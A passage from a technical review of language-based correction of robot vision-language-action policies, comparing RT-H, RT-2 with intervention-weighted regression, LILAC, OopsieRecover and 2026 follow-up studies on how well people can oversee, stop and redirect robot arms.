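For comparison, they improved RT-2 with Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). RT-2 has no phrases to correct, so an operator took over the arm with virtual-reality controls, again collecting 30 successful episodes per task. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues developed IWR in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) after observing that people tend to take over at the most delicate moments, such as when inserting a pod into a coffee machine. IWR gives extra weight to the person's actions at those moments during training. The robot's own actions stay in the training data to keep the policy from changing too much.

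| Policy and training on corrections | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, phrases only | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, phrases and actions | 40% | 49% |
| RT-2, teleoperated actions (IWR) | 25% | 13% |

Training RT-H on the actions as well as the phrases helped less. The actions during a correction came from RT-H itself, and some were poor. For instance, the arm sometimes barely moved after grasping the jar lid, and the retrained policy learned to do the same.

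Belkhale and colleagues offer three likely reasons for RT-2's decline: each task had little data, they did only one round of corrections, and the teleoperated movements may have differed too much from the original training data. RT-H's corrected actions came from its own policy, so they were more consistent with what it had already learned.

Only the last of these reasons can explain why RT-H improved and RT-2 got worse, because RT-H also had 30 episodes per task and one round. In the original IWR experiments, success at threading a rod through a ring rose from 58% to 84% after one round and to 87% after three. But those experiments used small networks in simulation, and interventions made up half of each training batch, compared with about 4% of the mixture for RT-2. The drop may therefore reflect this way of applying IWR to a very large model more than teleoperated corrections in general.

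RT-2 also started out weaker than RT-H, and each policy's corrections dealt with its own failures, so the operators were not fixing the same mistakes. The researchers compared the change in each policy's success rate to allow for this, but that does not make the corrections equivalent. A more direct test would have trained RT-H on teleoperated corrections too.

RT-H's improvement is more convincing than RT-2's decline, because RT-H had about 18 more successes in 80 trials, while RT-2 had about ten fewer. The results for individual tasks are much less certain, since each task had only ten trials. The experiments measured how well the policy worked after correction, but not how easily a newcomer could correct it. Unlike the LILAC researchers, Belkhale and colleagues did not survey users or compare how participants fared with different methods.

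RT-H got worse at one task after learning from corrections. It usually grasped the oatmeal packet, but then it kept predicting "close gripper" and never lifted the packet. The researchers suspect that "close gripper" was slightly too common in the corrections. They had occasionally seen the original RT-H get stuck in the same way, probably because the camera image hardly changes once the gripper has closed. This is a weakness of the hierarchy, since a wrong phrase can keep producing wrong actions. But the phrase also makes the problem easy to diagnose, and the operator can fix it by saying "move arm up".

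### Later systems

RT-H's scores are from 2024, and robot policies have changed considerably since then. In November 2026, Parada announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. An earlier model in that series, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), used an idea similar to RT-H's. It can write a short thought before it acts, such as "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". This improved its performance on multi-step tasks and let people see what it planned to do next.

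Other researchers have used language motions to improve training without giving the operator a phrase to correct. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on automatically generated phrases that include distances, such as "move left 5 cm". This helped the model control types of robot that it had not seen in training. During a task, only the part of the model that outputs actions runs, 25 times a second, because generating the phrases would be too slow.

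In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) revisited how detailed the phrases should be. Their policy accepts several kinds of command, including whole tasks, smaller steps, movements like RT-H's and points in the camera image. A person who could use any of them, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands, completed nearly every task. Movement phrases were the best single kind of command overall and worked especially well for tasks involving spatial relations. Pointing was better for unfamiliar objects, which the policy might not recognise by name. These results support using movement phrases for corrections, but also suggest RT-H's operators would have benefited from other kinds of command.

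Some designers now add a hierarchy only when they need one. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) recommends starting with a single-level model and choosing a hierarchy for purposes such as live user corrections or steps people can interpret.

RT-H's experiments also left open how well learned corrections carry over to new situations, because the researchers tested the retrained policy on the same eight tasks they had corrected. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, address this with a system that turns corrections into reusable rules and leaves the VLA itself unchanged. A person takes over the arm, demonstrates a better movement and describes the problem, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A model of images and text then writes a cost for undesirable movements:

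$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}})$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. In the mug example, it might be 1 only when the mug is near the plate. $C_{\text{correction}}$ would then measure how far the mug tilts, while $C_{\text{task}}$ penalises movements that do not advance the task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The system checks each rule against the recording. Just before the person took over, the cost should be higher than during the correction and high enough to trigger the rule. If the rule fails either check, the model revises it.

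When a rule applies during a later task, the VLA proposes several possible movements. The system predicts how each would move the relevant objects and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. If three proposals were equally good for the task but would tilt the mug by 20, 12 and 5 degrees, it would choose the last.

After a handful of corrections per task, OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of task stages in tests on real robots, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success with eight corrections, while fine-tuning the VLA on at least as many corrections reached 28%. It also learned from a single correction to avoid hitting the coffee machine's steam handle, and this rule prevented the collision in all ten new scenes the researchers tested.

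OopsieRecover requires more from the person than RT-H does, because someone has to demonstrate the solution as well as describe the problem. Its rules cover the positions and shapes of objects but not how hard the gripper presses. It also chooses from a limited set of proposed movements, so it cannot correct a mistake if none of them would work.

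## How far words let a person oversee a robot (2021–2026)

The LILA and RT-H papers both argue that their systems help a person stay in control. Karamcheti and colleagues write that LILA's users "retain agency" because they are responsible for the arm's motion. If the arm moves unsafely or against their wishes, they can stop supplying control, then reset the arm, give a new instruction or switch to a more complex control mode. Belkhale and colleagues write that a screen can display RT-H's language motion "for transparency", so that operators know what the robot was planning to do and can choose a better correction.

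Both arguments are about oversight, meaning a person's ability to see what a robot is about to do, stop it, redirect it and make the change last. The ILIAD Lab's main goal was to make robot arms easier to steer, and the main goal of RT-H's developers was a policy that could learn many different tasks. Judging the systems by how well they support oversight therefore means interpreting experiments that had other goals.

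### LILAC and RT-H compared

| | LILAC | RT-H |
|---|---|---|
| See what is coming | The user watches the arm and learns what the stick does by pushing it | A screen can show the phrase for the next movement |
| Stop the robot | Let go of the stick | Enter correction mode and choose a different movement |
| Redirect it | Say a correction, then steer | Replace the phrase |
| Make the change last | Not possible | Retrain the model on recorded corrections |

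LILAC is much easier to stop than RT-H. Its arm moves only in response to the joystick, so letting go stops it even if the system has completely misunderstood the user. RT-H keeps moving the arm by itself, and none of the 14 basic phrases that Belkhale and colleagues list is a command to stay still, so anyone using RT-H outside a laboratory would want a separate stop button.

An RT-H operator also has to notice a problem in time. Cui and colleagues argue that people can often do this, because someone who sees an arm diving towards a glass bowl knows what is about to happen and how to prevent it. RT-H's phrase adds little warning because the model predicts it only one step ahead. At the speed of the largest RT-2, which has the same architecture, a new phrase could appear at most about a second before the movement begins. If the movement lasts for several steps, the operator may still have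 time to read the phrase and interrupt. But seeing the phrase probably helps more with choosing a correction than with noticing that the robot needs one.

Some evidence suggests that operators can redirect RT-H in ways that its training data for a task did not cover. The arm pulled a napkin from its dispenser both when the operator sent it right and down and when the operator sent it up and backward. It moved away from the pistachio jar on command, although its task was to close the jar. With a few well-timed corrections, it also completed four tasks that were missing from its training data, including wiping a table with a sponge and unstacking cups. Belkhale and colleagues present these as examples and do not report how often such corrections failed.

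Making a correction last is harder. LILAC cannot retain corrections, and RT-H must be retrained to do so. DROC avoids that delay by storing corrections for reuse. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes another policy that learned from verbal corrections. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues point out in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) that this kind of training requires new data and redeployment whenever the setting changes. Until the retrained policy is deployed, a person may have to keep correcting the same mistake.

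### Does the arm do what the phrase says?

RT-H's display is useful only if the arm's movement matches the phrase on the screen, and the design doesn't guarantee that. The action query includes the camera image and the task as well as the phrase. If the image and task suggested moving forward, the model could move the arm forward even when the phrase was "move arm up".

The labelling program derived each phrase from the action itself, so training strongly encouraged the model to rely on the phrase. The data therefore contained no examples in which the phrase called for one movement and the demonstrator made another. A correction often creates a similar conflict, because the operator asks for something other than what the policy would have done.

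Belkhale and colleagues report how much the movements labelled with each phrase varied. For "move arm forward", the arm moved forward by an average of 7.7 units per step, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Its average sideways and vertical movements were only −0.5 and −1.4. These figures describe recorded demonstrations, not RT-H's own actions. The averages were bound to match the phrase because the labelling program gave it to steps in which the arm mainly moved forward.

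A direct test would give RT-H a phrase, run the labelling program on the resulting movement and count how often the label matched the phrase. Some phrases would need to go against the task. Belkhale and colleagues do not report such a test.

RT-H's high success rate under human correction is encouraging indirect evidence, since it would be hard to explain if the phrases made no difference. The jar example is stronger evidence, because the task did not require the arm to move away. But operators can see when a phrase fails and try another, so they could reach a high success rate even if the arm did not follow some of their corrections.

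Researchers have tested the connection more directly in VLAs that write out their reasoning before they act. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) changed which objects one policy's reasoning mentioned. Correct reasoning restored much of the success the robot had lost because of a wrong instruction, while wrong reasoning made it fail more often even when the instruction was right. These effects show that the reasoning did more than restate what was already clear from the camera image.

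The written reasoning therefore influenced the arm but did not fully control it, and correct reasoning helped less than the researchers had predicted. They tested only one policy, in simulation. They also describe earlier work by Zawalski and colleagues, in which using human feedback to rewrite a policy's reasoning once per attempt raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Text that a person can edit to help a robot is also a security risk, because an intruder could edit it to misdirect the robot.

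### Responding to words without obeying them

Changing a robot's instruction can change its behaviour without making it do what the new instruction asks. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguished a mere change in behaviour from following the new instruction by changing the requested object and leaving the scene as it was. In one case, they asked for barbecue sauce where the original instruction named tomato sauce. The new object was always visible and within reach.

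They tested two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They also tested FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. All four usually went for the object in the original instruction:

| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
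| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies were still sensitive to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set of ten different tasks that share one scene. It fell much less, from 98.8% to 66.4%, on a set in which every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the two VLAs, and it could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly, even though this information rarely determined where the arm went.

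Jiang and colleagues note that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with the same task, so a policy can often succeed by recognising the scene. That is a good reason to test RT-H with phrases that conflict with its image and task. RT-H would not necessarily fail, because its operators changed short movement phrases, whereas Jiang and colleagues changed the object in an instruction for a whole task. Training also matters, as a person could complete nearly every task using Chen and colleagues' steerable policy, which they trained on several kinds of command.

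Small changes in wording can affect whether a policy carries out an instruction. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that $\pi_{0.5}$ turned on a simulated stove every time for "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". An earlier model, $\pi_0$, put an aubergine on a sponge in 69% of attempts when the instruction included its colour and 8% when it did not, even though the model had been trained on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to phrasing. Watts and Cui compared hundreds of pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chance cannot explain the two large gaps above, because each phrase was tried at least 50 times.

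But a policy that does equally well with any wording may not be using the words at all. On tasks from $\pi_{0.5}$'s fine-tuning data, convoluted instructions cut its success rate from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, it succeeded about 50% of the time whether the instruction was standard, natural or convoluted. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to.

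They also collected requests from 37 people, who watched a video of each task and described it in their own words. $\pi_0$ succeeded in 23% of its attempts at these requests. A language model then rewrote the requests using 10 to 20 rules it had derived from earlier trials, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". This raised success to about 28%.

Someone correcting a robot in a hurry is unlikely to know which synonym will work. RT-H's shortcut keys partly avoid this problem because the operator does not have to choose the wording of common phrases. Belkhale and colleagues do not report whether typing "raise the arm" works as well as "move arm up".

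### Which failures a sentence can repair

Some failures may be hard to fix with a short correction, even one the robot responds to reliably. Kwon and colleagues examined the failures of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on 90 simulated tasks. For about half of the instructions that led to failures, the robot misunderstood the task, such as by taking the wrong bowl when told to take the middle one. For just under a quarter, it picked the wrong object even though the instruction directly described the right one. For a similar share, it reached the right object but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force. For the remaining 5–7%, it completed the first step and abandoned the second.

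Their correction method deals only with errors of distance or force. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window. The system then adds a correction $\delta_t$ to the policy's action $a_t$:

$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t$

The word "more" means 0.5 to 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows. Suppose the language model chooses 0.6. The correction starts at zero after one second, builds to 0.6 downwards and returns to zero by the end of the next second. If the policy is commanding a downward step of 0.1 when the correction peaks, the arm receives a downward command of 0.7. Once the correction ends, the policy continues alone.

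The policy never receives the sentence, so the method can work even if the policy follows instructions badly. But the method cannot convey a correction that changes the target, such as "the other bowl".

Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, which made the arm miss its grasps. They wrote one sentence for each failing run of ten trials and reused it throughout the run. Successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. For folding a shirt and stacking boxes, successes stayed at 0 out of 30.

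In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks but only 33 of 328 on new tasks, where most failures were of kinds the method does not address. Some of the recovered attempts might have succeeded on a second try without a correction, which the researchers did not test. The researchers also wrote the corrections themselves, so the results do not show how well other people would do. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, it recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the person's sense of size and timing mattered more than the use of language.

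Other kinds of correction can fix some failures that this method cannot. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, gave users six direction keys for steering the policy $\pi_0$-FAST. Each key press sets the broad shape of the policy's next planned movement, and the policy fills in the details. For two instructions, the policy always picked up the wrong block without steering. Steering it towards the right one raised success to 100%, even though the steering supplied less than a quarter of the data encoding the arm's movements.

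Seven people then used the keys on two household tasks. Their help raised the robot's success rate from 10.0% to 72.5% at putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% at swapping objects. Chan and Kao argue that language is poorly suited to fine corrections in real time. But their study compared steering with leaving the robot to work alone, so it does not show whether keys are better than spoken corrections. RT-H's directional phrases might also have guided the arm to the right block.

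Corrections can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues applied one of their corrections to all 50 attempts at a task that involved putting a mug in a microwave. It fixed five of the nine failures but turned eight of the 41 successes into failures.

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, studied how to avoid this when a trained model, rather than a person, changes the instruction during a task. A second component predicts how much the new wording will help, and the robot keeps its original instruction if the predicted benefit is too small. To choose the cut-off, the researchers collected cases in which rewording had lowered success, and set it so that only about a tenth of the benefits predicted for those cases were above it.

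Jeong and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that allowed rewording whenever the predicted benefit was not negative. In simulated cases where rewording was harmful, the system reworded the instruction 38.9% of the time under the simpler rule and 9.3% of the time under the stricter cut-off. On a real arm, the figure fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. Overall success in simulation was 76.0% with the stricter cut-off, compared with 70.9% when the system always reworded the instruction. They can guarantee the 10% limit only when new situations resemble the ones they used to set it.
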